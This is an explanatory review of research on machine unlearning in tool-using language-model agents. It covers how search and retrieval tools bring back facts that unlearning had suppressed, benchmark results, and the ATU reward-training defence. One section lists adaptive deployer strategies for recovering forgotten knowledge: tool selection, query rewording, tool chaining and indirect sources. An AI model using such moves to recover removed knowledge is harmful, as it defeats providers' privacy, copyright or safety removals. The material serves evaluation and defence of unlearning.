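# Recovering unlearned knowledge through tools: adaptive deployers and how to measure resistance to them

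## Unlearning, tool-using agents and the deployer as adversary

Machine unlearning means changing a trained language model so that it no longer produces chosen knowledge but keeps the rest of its abilities. An engineer can't find and delete a single fact, such as a novelist's birthplace, because training spreads everything the model learns across billions of numbers, called weights. Retraining the model from scratch on data without the unwanted material would solve the problem cleanly, but it is too expensive to do for every request. Unlearning is a cheaper substitute that usually involves a short round of extra training.

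An unlearned model connected to a search engine or a database can look up a fact instead of remembering it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, call this tool-mediated recovery. They also trained models against it with a two-stage method named agentic tool unlearning (ATU), which reduced the recovery but did not eliminate it. How well unlearning holds up therefore depends a lot on whoever connects the tools. Researchers have barely measured how much such a person could recover by changing the attack whenever it fails.

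### Why a model should forget, and how

Many requests to make a model forget something are based on privacy or copyright. In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, for instance after they withdraw consent. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), cites this and similar laws as a reason to develop unlearning. On copyright, the New York Times, for example, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, claiming that the companies trained models on its articles. Another motive is safety, since some knowledge is hazardous, including parts of biology and computer security. The experiments on tool-using agents have mostly used less hazardous material, such as facts about novelists, the plots of children's books and invented people.

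These motives do not all require the same kind of unlearning. Ren and colleagues distinguish removal, where the knowledge leaves the weights, from suppression, where the model behaves as if it had forgotten but the weights may still encode the knowledge. Data-protection law may require removal, while suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge. Ren and colleagues also review findings that many methods designed for removal may only suppress knowledge.

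An experiment starts with a forget target, which is the person, book or other subject whose facts the model should forget. The forget set contains questions the model should no longer answer, and the retain set contains questions it should still answer. Without a retain set, a model that stopped answering any questions would get a perfect score. Chen and colleagues draw part of their retain set from related facts in the target's domain, where models easily refuse questions they should still answer. Ren and colleagues define perfect forgetting as p*, the output distribution of a model retrained without the forget data, and unlearning as the search for the distribution closest to p*.

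Three methods for suppressing recall are common in this literature. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, adjusting the weights to make the known answer y to a forget question x less probable. Refusal tuning trains the model to answer every forget question with a stock reply, such as "I don't know". *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduces negative preference optimisation (NPO), which adapts a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO treats the forget answer as rejected, uses no preferred answer, and lowers the forget answer's probability relative to its probability under the model before unlearning.

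NPO is the gentler of the two probability-lowering methods because of how its loss behaves at low probabilities. Let π be the probability that the model gives to answer y. Gradient ascent minimises log π, which has no lower bound, so the loss can keep falling however small π gets, and the training can wreck the model's other abilities in the process. NPO minimises (2/β) log(1 + (π/π_ref)^β), where π_ref is the same probability in the original model and β is a constant. This loss levels off as π approaches zero, so the updates to the weights shrink.

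All of this is parametric unlearning, which acts only on what the model recalls from its weights. Three benchmarks for it matter here. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, so a model can know about them only what the experimenters taught it. *RWKU* (2024) targets 200 real celebrities, with 13,131 probes for the facts to be forgotten, more than half of them phrased as attacks, and 11,379 probes for neighbouring knowledge. *MUSE* (2024) uses longer texts (news articles and the Harry Potter books) and six criteria, which range from verbatim recall to preserved usefulness. GPT-4 wrote the *MUSE* questions from excerpts and was told to copy each short answer word for word, so a search tool that finds the right passage also finds the reference answer.

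TOFU and MUSE were designed for models without tools. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a newer test suite for unlearned agents, points out that both check only the final answer, so a model that refuses to answer counts as having forgotten.

### The agent as a loop

A tool-using agent is a language model inside a small program. The program hands the model a question and a list of tools. The model then writes either a final answer or a structured request to run one of the tools. If it writes a request, the program runs the tool, appends the returned text (the observation) to the conversation, and hands everything back to the model. The loop goes round until the model answers or reaches a limit, which Yu and colleagues set at six rounds. Chen and colleagues write the whole run, or trajectory, as

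τ = (x, a₁, o₁, …, a_K, o_K, y)

where x is the question, each a_k an action of the model, o_k the observation that follows it, and y the final answer.

One of their cases has K = 1. The question x is what Harry Potter put in his mouth just before he waded into the lake for the second task. Without tools, the model wrongly answered "a sugar Quill". With tools, it sent a search request (a₁) to a local database of passages from the books. The observation o₁ contained a line in which Harry grabs the gillyweed and pockets it, so the model had to do little more than copy the word to give its final answer y, "gillyweed".

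The labels on this case refer to a base model, before any unlearning, so it only illustrates the mechanism. But an unlearned model did the same with a fill-in-the-blank question about Stephen King's nickname. It called him the King of Fantasy on its own, but answered "Horror" with a search tool.

Better unlearning of the weights would not have helped. Even a model retrained without any Harry Potter text, which is Ren and colleagues' ideal, could still read the word in the passage. This is how an NPO-unlearned model in Chen and colleagues' tests scored 44.6 on RWKU's forget questions by itself and 68.6 with tools (lower means better forgetting).

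Researchers disagree about where in the trajectory a leak counts. Chen and colleagues check only the final answer, y. Yu and colleagues count a question as leaked if the secret appears anywhere in the run: in the model's written reasoning, its tool requests, the observations, the answer, or a summary that the experimenters request afterwards. In one of their examples, a filter removes an invented man's date of birth from the final answer, but the date remains in the database's reply. That run would pass under Chen and colleagues' rule but fails under Yu and colleagues' rule. The stricter rule seems a little odd when the deployer owns the tools, since such a deployer can read the database without the model's help, and it is debatable whether a model that only repeats what it retrieved has failed to unlearn it.

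### What the provider controls after release

Chen and colleagues' threat model has two parties. The provider unlearns the target, releases the model, and has no control after that. The deployer builds an agent from the model and chooses its prompts, its tools and the sources behind the tools. Recovery succeeds if the final answer reveals the target, whether the fact came from a tool or from a remnant in the weights. One of their runs shows why the rule should cover both. Asked where the author King was born, the unlearned model ran a search, reported that it had found nothing specific, and then answered Portland, Maine, citing "general knowledge".

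The provider here cannot filter search results, watch the run or switch off a tool, so any protection must be in the weights themselves. Chen and colleagues give the deployer control over prompts, tools and data sources. They do not include further training of the model, though anyone who downloads openly released weights could attempt it.

In their scenario, a provider suppresses memorised content from copyrighted or licensed books before releasing a model. A developer elsewhere then builds a general research or writing assistant on it and turns on web search or document retrieval to make the answers more complete and accurate. When a user asks about a fact from one of the books, the model alone may fail to answer, but the assistant can find the passage and reproduce it.

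The developer in this example undoes the unlearning without meaning to, and may never have heard of it. "Adversary" here means anyone in a position to undo the provider's work, whatever they intend. A deployer who does want to recover the fact can use the same methods deliberately.

### Similar names, different jobs

*Tool Unlearning for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng and Amiri, 2025) uses "tool unlearning" to mean making a model forget a tool. Its method, ToolDelete, is for models trained on demonstrations of particular tools, whose weights therefore encode the skill of using them. The paper gives the example of a healthcare system whose model can call an interface for patient data. If somebody finds a security hole in the interface, the model should lose the ability to call it. Unlearning succeeds if, on average over the tools to be forgotten, the unlearned model f′ has no more knowledge of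 a tool t than f₀, the model before it learned to use tools. In symbols, the average of g(f₀, t) − g(f′, t) should be zero or more, where g measures knowledge of tool t. Despite its name, tool unlearning does not address the gillyweed case, because the deployer there uses an ordinary search tool that the model ought to keep.

In *Agentic Unlearning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the title term for unlearning in agents that keep a stored memory of past conversations, such as a medical assistant that follows a patient over many sessions. A fact can be in both the weights and the memory of such an agent, so deleting it from one place is not enough. The model can regenerate the fact from its weights and write it back into memory, or it can find the fact in a leftover summary and repeat it. Wang and colleagues call this backflow. Their remedy, Synchronized Backflow Unlearning, first blocks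 and deletes the memory records, along with summaries that depend on those records alone. It then trains the weights until the model's output on forget questions resembles that of a randomly initialised model. The procedure assumes that whoever does the unlearning also holds the memory, which the provider in Chen and colleagues' setting does not.

ATU leaves the tools in place, and the fact remains available outside the model. It trains the model in simulated tool environments and penalises runs that pursue or reveal the fact, so that the model learns not to fetch or repeat it.

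Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, use the term "agent unlearning" to cover weights, memory and tools. They extend TOFU with stored memories and 800 local web pages. The pages are necessary because TOFU's authors are fictional, so a search engine could not find facts about them. Contrary to Chen and colleagues' results, scores fell on both forget and retain questions when agents had a search tool. This looks more like agents performing poorly than forgetting, and Lin and colleagues do not interpret it as better unlearning.

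### Four moves for a determined deployer

Chen and colleagues close with a list of what a stronger adversary might do, which the gillyweed question can illustrate. The deployer could optimise the choice of tools by trying an encyclopedia, a web search and a book database, then keeping whichever one the model answers from most readily. They could reformulate the query to ask for a plant that lets a swimmer breathe under water, without mentioning a wizard. They could chain several tools, using one call to find the right chapter, another to list the objects in it and a third to find out what each object does. Or they could use indirect sources that contain the fact, such as a quiz or a film review.

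Chen and colleagues named these moves as future work and did not test them together. They did test five fixed instructions that make the model use its tools or copy the tools' output, and they tested swapping several search tools for others of the same type. They chose each of these attacks in advance. An adaptive adversary changes the attack in response to the defence and the results of earlier attempts. This is at least as hard a test, because the adversary can start with the fixed attacks and then try others.

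K-Bench has a similar limit. Yu and colleagues send a fixed set of questions and never follow up on what a run revealed. They say this makes their leak rates lower bounds.

On paper, at least, Lin and colleagues have already written the adaptive adversary into the definition. They score an agent A by its worst case,

Rec(A) = sup E[S(τ)]

where S measures how much of the target knowledge a trajectory gives away, E averages over the forget questions, and the supremum (the least upper bound) runs over the ways of running the agent and over every permitted strategy of prompting and tool use. The agent counts as unlearned if this figure stays below a chosen threshold and its usefulness on retained knowledge drops by no more than another. A finite list of attacks can only bound such a figure from below. What experimenters can map in practice is a robustness boundary: the range of attacks, and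 of budgets for carrying them out, within which recovery stays below a stated limit.

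## How much forgotten knowledge returns when a model is given tools

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues model a deployer who makes little effort to recover the forgotten knowledge. They placed each unlearned model in Qwen-Agent, an agent framework, and connected tools that a developer might switch on, including web search, a page reader and Wikipedia search. They told the model that the questions concerned famous people or Harry Potter, and instructed it to use tools when unsure. They did not reword the questions or change the tools after seeing which answers the model did not give.

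Live search results change over time, so Chen and colleagues added two local databases that give repeatable results. One holds summaries about public figures, and the other passages from the Harry Potter texts used in MUSE. These databases favoured recovery, so a deployer who relied on the live web alone might recover less.

For the questions about real people, the forget score is ROUGE-L recall. This is the length of the longest sequence of words that the model's answer and the reference answer share in the same order, divided by the length of the reference. If the reference is "Portland, Maine", any answer with those two words in that order scores 100, whatever else it contains. Chen and colleagues average the scores for each person and then across people, using the first 100 targets in RWKU.

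### Most of the lost ground comes back

Qwen-3-4B, a small open model, scored 57.7 on these questions before unlearning. NPO lowered the score to 44.6, and tools then raised it to 68.6, well above the starting point. The original model also did better with tools, reaching 74.6, which is a sensible ceiling for what an unlearned agent could recover. The share of lost ground that tools restore is then

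(68.6 − 44.6) / (74.6 − 44.6) = 80%.

The numerator is what the unlearned model gained from tools, and the denominator is what it would have needed to gain to match the original model with the same tools. The last column of the table applies this formula to the scores that Chen and colleagues report for each model and method. The percentages themselves do not appear in their paper.

| Test and model | Unlearning method | Original, no tools | Unlearned, no tools | Unlearned, with tools | Original, with tools | Share restored |
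|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU, Qwen-3-4B | NPO | 57.7 | 44.6 | 68.6 | 74.6 | 80% |
| RWKU, Qwen-3-4B | Refusal tuning | 57.7 | 42.9 | 67.5 | 74.6 | 78% |
| RWKU, Qwen-3-4B | DPO | 57.7 | 51.1 | 67.1 | 74.6 | 68% |
| RWKU, Qwen-3-4B | Gradient ascent | 57.7 | 45.8 | 61.1 | 74.6 | 53% |
| RWKU, Qwen-2.5-7B | NPO | 49.3 | 35.1 | 61.7 | 67.6 | 82% |
| RWKU, Qwen-3-8B | NPO | 58.2 | 28.3 | 86.0 | 86.7 | 99% |
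| MUSE Books, Qwen-3-4B | NPO | 37.9 | 9.7 | 29.8 | 43.3 | 60% |
| MUSE Books, Qwen-2.5-7B | NPO | 17.7 | 10.0 | 32.9 | 34.9 | 92% |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) here trains the model to prefer an invented answer over the true one. In seven of the eight rows, the unlearned model revealed more with tools than the original model did without them. The exception is Qwen-3-4B on the Harry Potter books, where the unlearned model scored 29.8 with tools and the original scored 37.9 without them.

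Without tools, unlearning appears to work best on Qwen-3-8B among the RWKU results, since NPO halved its forget score. With tools, almost all of that reduction disappeared. The unlearned agent even outscored the original agent on direct questions (92.9 to 67.9) and on fill-in-the-blank questions.

Tool use may explain part of this. Chen and colleagues found that unlearning generally made the 4B model call tools more often on forget questions, with the NPO version calling them on 76.6% of those questions. A model that has lost an answer is more likely to be unsure, and the instructions were to use tools when unsure. The original model may sometimes answer from an incorrect memory without calling a tool.

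Tools also repaired damage that the provider did not intend. NPO had lowered Qwen-3-8B's score on neighbouring knowledge, which the model was supposed to keep, from 69.5 to 45.1. With tools, the score rose to 80.7. A developer who noticed that the released model answered questions about writers poorly would therefore have a good reason to add search, which would also recover the facts the provider had meant to remove.

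### How much of this is recovery?

The percentages overstate recovery in one way, because tools also help a model that has forgotten nothing. The original Qwen-3-4B gained 16.9 points from tools, more than the version trained with gradient ascent (15.3) or the DPO version (16.0).

Comparing the original and unlearned models under equal conditions also shows this. With gradient ascent, the unlearned model scored 11.9 points below the original without tools and 13.5 points below it with them, so the effect of unlearning persisted even though both models scored higher with tools. NPO's effect on these questions largely disappeared when the model could search. The gap shrank from 13.1 points to 6.0, and on Qwen-3-8B it shrank from 29.9 to 0.7. (These differences are again calculated by subtraction.)

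It is unclear why gradient ascent resists recovery better. With tools, its score on direct questions rose only from 38.1 to 39.8, while its score on attack-style questions rose from 54.9 to 74.2. Refusal tuning shows a similar split, with tools adding only 5.8 points on direct questions but nearly 28 on fill-in-the-blank ones. Perhaps the trained refusals carried over to the agent only for direct questions. NPO had no such protection, and its score on direct questions rose from 27.5 to 78.3.

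Tools supplied some answers that the original model had not stored, or at least could not produce. Asked which collection of novellas marked Stephen King's departure from horror, the original Qwen model answered *The Dark Tower*. With a search tool, it gave the correct answer, *Different Seasons*. When an unlearned model does the same, calling it "recovery" slightly overstates what happened, because the tool supplied new information.

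How much this matters depends on why the provider unlearned the target. If the provider wants to stop an assistant from reproducing facts from a licensed book, the absolute score matters, and a gradient-ascent model that scores 61.1 with tools has failed regardless of the original model's score. If the aim is to remove the influence of some training data, the fair comparison is with a model that never saw the data and has the same tools. Chen and colleagues did not train such a model, so nobody knows how close it would come to the ceiling.

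### The agent program or the tools

Putting a model in an agent changes its instructions and answer format as well as its access to information. Either of the first two changes could bring back a fact that unlearning had only suppressed, in which case an effect of the prompt would look like an effect of the tools.

Chen and colleagues separated the effect of the tools from that of the agent program by running the same program on Qwen-3-4B with every tool disabled. For the NPO model, the program alone raised the forget score by 1.2 points, from 44.6 to 45.8. Enabling the tools added another 22.8 points, about 95% of the total rise. The original model gained 4.5 points from the program and 12.4 from the tools, so the program mattered somewhat more for the model that had not undergone unlearning.

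This is good evidence that the prompt alone does not undo NPO, at least for this model and these questions. Chen and colleagues made this comparison for only one model and one unlearning method, before their second stage of training, and they give single scores without margins of error. A difference of 1.2 points may be noise, but one of 22.8 is unlikely to be. They do not give the same breakdown for the much larger rise on Qwen-3-8B.

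The 22.8 points measure the effect of having tools available, not how much knowledge the model copied from tool results. One of the published runs shows that the two differ.

### A leak after a failed search

In the run about King's birthplace, the unlearned agent gave the answer from "general knowledge" after its search failed. The question mentioned only "King" and his themes of horror and suspense. Without tools, the same model had replied that Robert Louis Stevenson was born in Edinburgh.

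If the agent's account is right, the birthplace was still in the weights, even though the standalone test did not elicit it. The search request or its results would have changed the context enough for the model to produce it, as one would expect if NPO had only suppressed the fact. Wang and colleagues warn of the same mechanism in agents with memory, where retrieved text can reactivate traces that remain in the weights. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) mentions related earlier attacks in which an adversary describes the forgotten concept in the prompt and the model fills in the rest.

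A model's explanation of where it got an answer is weak evidence, but it could still affect how to read the figures. Chen and colleagues score this run as a complete leak and count it towards the agent's total with tools, even though, by the agent's account, the search did not supply the answer. If that account is right, filtering every search result would not have stopped the leak, but more thorough removal from the weights might have.

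One run cannot show how common this is. Chen and colleagues' program records every tool call and observation, so someone could check each leaked answer against the text the tools returned. Answers that appear nowhere in that text must have come from the model. Counting them would give only a lower limit on leaks from the weights, because a model might also know some of the answers it finds.

### When search makes agents worse

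In AUBench, Lin and colleagues' October 2026 benchmark, adding search had the opposite effect. The benchmark uses TOFU's invented authors, with 200 forget questions about ten of them and 3,800 retain questions about the rest. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B first learned about these authors and then went through one of three kinds of unlearning: NPO, gradient difference (GD) or KL minimisation (KL). GD and KL both apply gradient ascent to the forget questions. To protect the rest, GD keeps training the model on retain questions, while KL penalises it for departing from its original word probabilities on them.

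Lin and colleagues tested each of the six unlearned models alone, with a stored memory, with search over local web pages, and with both. Search lowered every score. On average, the forget score fell from 29.7 to 12.9, but the retain score also fell, from 34.9 to 17.3, so the lower forget score is not evidence of better forgetting.

On Qwen3-8B, many of the low scores come from agents that returned no answer. With search, between 24% and 58% of its answers were empty, depending on the unlearning method and the question set. The GD version had the lowest forget score in the study, 4.1, and left 58% of the forget questions blank. It also left 53% of the retain questions blank, so the missing answers were hardly specific to the ten authors.

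Llama-3.1-8B gave no empty answers with search, and two of its three versions called the tool on at least 96% of questions, but they still answered badly. Lin and colleagues suggest a conflict of knowledge, in which unlearning changes the model's beliefs and the model then has difficulty reconciling them with what it reads. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* also examines whether unlearned models can still use forgotten knowledge when it is supplied to them, and calls the question largely overlooked.

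AUBench's results make the conflict explanation doubtful for Llama. KL barely changed that model. Its forget score was 47.9, against 49.8 for the original, and its retain score was 50.4, against 50.2. Yet adding search cut those scores to 16.9 and 24.8. Since the model had unlearned almost nothing, there was little to cause a conflict. The search tool, the agent's instructions or the scoring seem likelier causes of the drop. Testing the original model with search could have settled the question, but AUBench reports that model's scores only without tools.

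Scoring could contribute because AUBench uses token-level F1, which lowers the score for extra words. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of the reference that appears in the answer) and precision (the share of the answer that appears in the reference). "Stephen King was born in Portland, Maine" scores 100 on recall against the reference "Portland, Maine", but its F1 is only 44. TOFU's reference answers are often whole sentences, so a short correct answer also loses points. An agent that changed its style after reading web pages could score lower even if its facts stayed the same.

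By contrast, when Lin and colleagues gave all six models the same store of memories, built with Mem0, the forget score rose for five of them and the average retain score rose from 34.9 to 56.8. The largest rise in forget score was for Qwen3-8B after KL unlearning, from 16.8 to 30.1. Before unlearning, that model scored 43.6 without memory, so memory restored about half of the points lost (calculated from these scores).

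With both memory and search, the same model scored 36.9 on forget questions and 63.0 on retain questions. Its forget score was the lowest of the three Qwen versions when tested alone but the highest with both tools, so anyone choosing among them based on tests without tools would have picked the wrong one.

The complete agent scored 6.8 points higher on forget questions and 14.2 points higher on retain questions than it did with memory alone, but it called search on only 0.5% of the forget questions and 0.1% of the retain questions, so retrieved web pages can't explain the gains. Something else about the setup must have changed the answers, perhaps the instructions or the required format. Chen and colleagues found that this kind of effect was small in their own agent, at 1.2 points, but that figure shouldn't be assumed to apply to other agents.

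### Whether the answer was there to find

A more basic problem with the search results is that Lin and colleagues contradict themselves about what the search corpus contains. In the caption to their opening figure, they write that the agent's external stores hold no record of the author to be forgotten. But in the body of the paper, they write that they built the corpus from the profiles of all 200 authors, which would include the ten in the forget set.

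The results favour the fuller version, at least for memory. Lin and colleagues say that memory restores access to the target knowledge, which it could not do directly if the store held nothing about the target. One of their examples concerns Raven Marais, an invented author in the forget set with a lawyer father and a zoologist mother. The NPO-trained Qwen model left out the parents when it answered alone, but mentioned the zoologist mother when it had memory.

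With search, the model answered the same question about Marais by describing the childhood of a different person, Simon Makoni, in Harare. This may have happened because the index has no page on Marais, because it has the page but ranks it badly, or because the model read the right page and mixed up its contents.

If the caption is correct for the search corpus, the search condition did not test recovery, because the agents had nothing to recover. If the body text is correct, the answers were available and the agents failed to find or use them. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their totals cannot distinguish between failing to call the tool, failing to retrieve the right page and failing to write the answer. The retain scores are a problem in either case, because nobody claims that the pages on the other authors were missing, yet search halved those scores too. If an agent can't use search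 to answer permitted questions, testing it shows very little about whether unlearning would stop a competent agent from answering forbidden ones.

For this reason, the AUBench search scores do not contradict the results of Chen and colleagues. Their tools raised scores on neighbouring knowledge in every RWKU comparison, which shows that the tools were working and makes the rise in forget scores meaningful.

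*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a stricter check into a benchmark for agents that users ask to delete stored memories. Each of the benchmark's 50 long dialogues has a second version in which small talk replaces the requests to forget. A system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it could recall that fact in the second version, so a system that never stored the fact gets no credit.

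The same idea would work for search. An experimenter would give the original model the same tool, ask it the forget questions, and keep the ones it answers correctly. The unlearned model's score on those questions would measure how often it withholds an answer that a working agent can find. Chen and colleagues do part of this by running the original model with tools, but they compare average scores and do not filter individual questions.

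## Training a model not to recover knowledge through tools

Parametric unlearning trains a model only on questions and answers. This training includes no search results, so it doesn't teach the model to treat a passage about an unlearned subject, such as Stephen King, differently from any other passage. ATU, the method of Chen and colleagues, adds a second stage in which the model uses tools and receives less reward if it looks up or repeats the forgotten facts.

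### Stage 1: unlearning the weights

Stage 1 is ordinary unlearning. It looks for weights that minimise

L = L_forget + λ L_retain

where L_forget comes from the chosen method (NPO, for example) and falls as the model loses the forget answers, L_retain rises as it loses knowledge it should keep, and λ sets the balance between them.

The retain term is optional. Chen and colleagues list only forget data in their settings for gradient ascent and NPO, so those runs seem not to have used it. This might help explain why NPO damaged Qwen-3-8B's neighbouring knowledge so much before the model had any tools.

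### Stage 2: practice with tools, and a judge

Stage 2 starts from the Stage 1 model and places it in a simulated agent with tools such as web search and database lookup, where it answers forget and retain questions. A second model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, acts as the judge, and its weights stay fixed. The judge receives the question, tool calls, observations, final answer and reference answer, then gives the whole trajectory a single score from one of two scales.

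| Reward | Forget question | Retain question |
|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | Safe refusal, or a reply that gives nothing away | Correct and helpful answer, with suitable tool use |
| +0.5 | – | Partly correct answer, or a minor formatting fault |
| +0.3 | Ambiguous reply with no clear leak | – |
| 0.0 | – | Unclear answer, but no refusal or serious invention |
| −0.5 | Search for the target that exposes no answer | Wrong or unsupported answer, or irrelevant tool use |
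| −1.0 | Information about the target appears in the run | Needless refusal or serious invention |
| −2.0 | Final answer reveals or paraphrases the reference answer | – |

The retain questions keep the model from refusing everything. They cover related facts and general knowledge, and also include 80 tasks for eight utility tools unrelated to any target, such as checking a calendar for conflicts. These tasks are meant to prevent the model from no longer using tools at all.

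On the forget scale, the same search request can score −0.5 if the search engine returns nothing useful and −1.0 if it returns the fact, even though the model behaved identically up to that point.

Earlier unlearning methods used reinforcement learning on models without tools. *RULE* (2025) trains a model to refuse questions about what it should forget and answer permitted ones. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) introduces PURGE, which gives a reward of 1 when a reply contains no term from a forbidden list and 0 otherwise. ATU also scores what the model looks up before replying.

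### From four scores to an update

The training algorithm is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. The model attempts the same question several times, four in ATU, and GRPO compares each attempt with the others. The result is the attempt's advantage,

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / (std(R) + ε)

where R_i is the reward of run i, the mean and standard deviation cover the four runs, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes runs with a positive advantage more probable and runs with a negative advantage less probable.

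Suppose four runs on one forget question score +1.0, −0.5, −1.0 and −2.0. Their mean is −2.5 / 4 = −0.625. The squared distances from the mean add up to 4.6875. Dividing by three (one less than the number of runs) gives 1.5625, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 1.25.

| What the model did | Reward | Distance from mean | Advantage | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
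| Refused | +1.0 | +1.625 | +1.3 | Much more probable |
| Searched for the target, found nothing | −0.5 | +0.125 | +0.1 | Slightly more probable |
| Found the fact but did not repeat it | −1.0 | −0.375 | −0.3 | Somewhat less probable |
| Gave the answer | −2.0 | −1.375 | −1.1 | Much less probable |

Some programs divide by four instead of three, and Chen and colleagues do not specify which they use. Dividing by four gives advantages of about 1.50, 0.12, −0.35 and −1.27, which changes the size of the updates but not their direction. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate also depends on the size of the group and the variety of its rewards.

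The failed search has a negative reward but a positive advantage, so training slightly encourages it in this group. A run's advantage is positive whenever its reward is above the group's average. If three runs give the answer (−2.0 each) and the fourth finds the fact but withholds it (−1.0), the fourth has an advantage of 1.5, higher than that of the outright refusal above.

GRPO also applies the advantage to the whole run. When a run ends in a leak, the update therefore makes both the search request and the sentence that leaked the fact less probable, even if only one of them was a mistake.

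Two restraints keep the updates from going too far. GRPO clips the ratio between a run's new and old probability, so that a single batch has limited influence. The loss also contains a penalty,

β KL(π_θ ‖ π_θ₁)

where π_θ is the model in training, π_θ₁ is the Stage 1 model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as they drift apart. Here it is supposed to preserve both general ability and the forgetting from Stage 1.

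The reference model is the NPO model from Stage 1, which called tools on most forget questions, so the penalty encourages the tool calls that the rewards discourage. RULE uses a similar penalty with a more convenient reference. *Replay What Matters* (2026) describes RULE as first training the model to refuse and then keeping it close to that refusing version.

### When every run fails

If all four runs on a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) points out that such a question contributes nothing to the gradient. This is a danger in unlearning because a model that leaks in every run has no better run to learn from.

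Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, had this problem when they used GRPO on RWKU with Qwen2.5 models without tools. One of their rewards favoured useful answers about the wider topic that revealed nothing about the target. With this reward, training began to make progress for one target out of ten when it started from the original 3B model, and for none with the 7B model. In pilot runs with a simpler reward, increasing the group size from 8 attempts to 16 and then 32 did not help. A short round of supervised training on the desired kind of answer did help, because the model then produced such answers often enough for GRPO to reinforce them.

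ATU uses only four attempts per group and addresses the problem by adjusting the groups. On RWKU, Chen and colleagues try to ensure that each group for a forget question has at least two safe answers and two runs without tools. The safe answers include stock phrases such as "I do not know." In a group with two refusals at +1.0 and two leaks at −2.0, the refusals have advantages of about +0.87 and the leaks about −0.87, which gives the model a training signal.

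What the model learns then depends partly on which examples the trainers choose, much as in refusal tuning. The mix of successes and failures in the group also affects the size of the update. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) works out the reverse case, adding artificial failures to a group of correct answers. Each added failure raises the advantage of every correct answer, although the answers are no better.

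### How much recovery remains

The table gives Chen and colleagues' scores with tools before and after Stage 2. The "share restored" is again the fraction of the performance lost to unlearning that the model recovers with tools, calculated from the published scores.

| Test and model | Stage 1 method | Forget score before → after | Share restored before → after | Retained knowledge before → after |
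|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU, Qwen-3-4B | NPO | 68.6 → 47.5 | 80% → 10% | 60.6 → 55.8 |
| RWKU, Qwen-3-4B | Refusal tuning | 67.5 → 52.2 | 78% → 29% | 67.8 → 61.7 |
| RWKU, Qwen-3-4B | DPO | 67.1 → 53.9 | 68% → 12% | 66.4 → 67.6 |
| RWKU, Qwen-3-4B | Gradient ascent | 61.1 → 51.6 | 53% → 20% | 64.4 → 65.4 |
| RWKU, Qwen-2.5-7B | NPO | 61.7 → 41.5 | 82% → 20% | 77.2 → 71.1 |
| RWKU, Qwen-3-8B | NPO | 86.0 → 33.8 | 99% → 9% | 80.7 → 85.7 |
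| MUSE Books, Qwen-3-4B | NPO | 29.8 → 15.8 | 60% → 18% | 56.7 → 55.1 |
| MUSE Books, Qwen-2.5-7B | NPO | 32.9 → 22.4 | 92% → 50% | 44.1 → 40.5 |

Recovery fell in every row, but by very different amounts. On Qwen-3-8B, tools had undone almost all of the unlearning, and Stage 2 removed nearly all of that recovery. After Stage 2, Qwen-2.5-7B still recovered half of the unlearned knowledge on the Harry Potter books.

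The best evidence that Stage 2 acts on tool use comes from running the agent with its tools switched off. For Qwen-3-4B after NPO, the score without tools barely changed, from 45.8 before Stage 2 to 45.1 after it. With tools, the score fell from 68.6 to 47.5, so the gain from tools shrank from 22.8 points to 2.4. Stage 2 apparently did not remove whatever knowledge remained in the weights, and an agent scoring 47.5 still produces much of the content of the reference answers. The original model scored 57.7 without tools.

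The model also kept searching on most forget questions, with its tool-use rate falling from 76.6% to 63.6%. Its forget score fell by 21.1 points. Even if every question on which the model stopped searching had gone from a perfect score to zero, that would explain only about 13 points of the drop. The rest must come from what the model did when it still searched, whether it wrote worse requests or left out what it found.

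A lower tool-use rate could also mean that the model had become reluctant to use tools in general. To check, Chen and colleagues wrote 40 tasks for four kinds of tool that were absent from training, including airline booking and spreadsheet editing. The Stage 2 model solved 35, the Stage 1 model 37 and the original model 32. A difference of two tasks could be chance, so there is no sign of a general collapse in tool use. But these tasks are more like the utility tasks from training than like research, so the scores on neighbouring knowledge are a better guide to whether the model can still look up permitted facts about writers.

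Those scores fell in five of the eight rows, by between 1.6 and 6.1 points. The largest loss occurred twice, with NPO on Qwen-2.5-7B and with refusal tuning on Qwen-3-4B. The refusal-tuned model also dropped from 45.2 to 38.4 on general trivia questions. Fluency changed by about 1% or less for all four versions of Qwen-3-4B. The loss of retained knowledge is modest, but it affects facts close to the target, which a user of a literary research assistant would ask about.

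### Simpler training and other judges

Stage 2 may be more complicated than necessary, so Chen and colleagues compared it with two simpler methods that start from the same NPO model: refusal tuning and trajectory-level DPO. In trajectory-level DPO, the model makes four attempts at each question, the judge picks the best and worst, and the model learns to prefer the best. They also repeated ATU with a smaller and a larger judge from a newer model family.

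| Training after NPO | Forget score with tools | Neighbouring knowledge | Training time for this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 60.6 | – |
| Refusal tuning | 59.9 | 58.8 | 1.10 hours |
| Trajectory-level DPO | 58.1 | 60.5 | 1.35 hours |
| ATU, Qwen2.5-7B judge | 47.5 | 55.8 | 1.97 hours |
| ATU, Qwen3-4B judge | 53.1 | 46.9 | Not given |
| ATU, Qwen3-8B judge | 60.0 | 62.6 | Not given |

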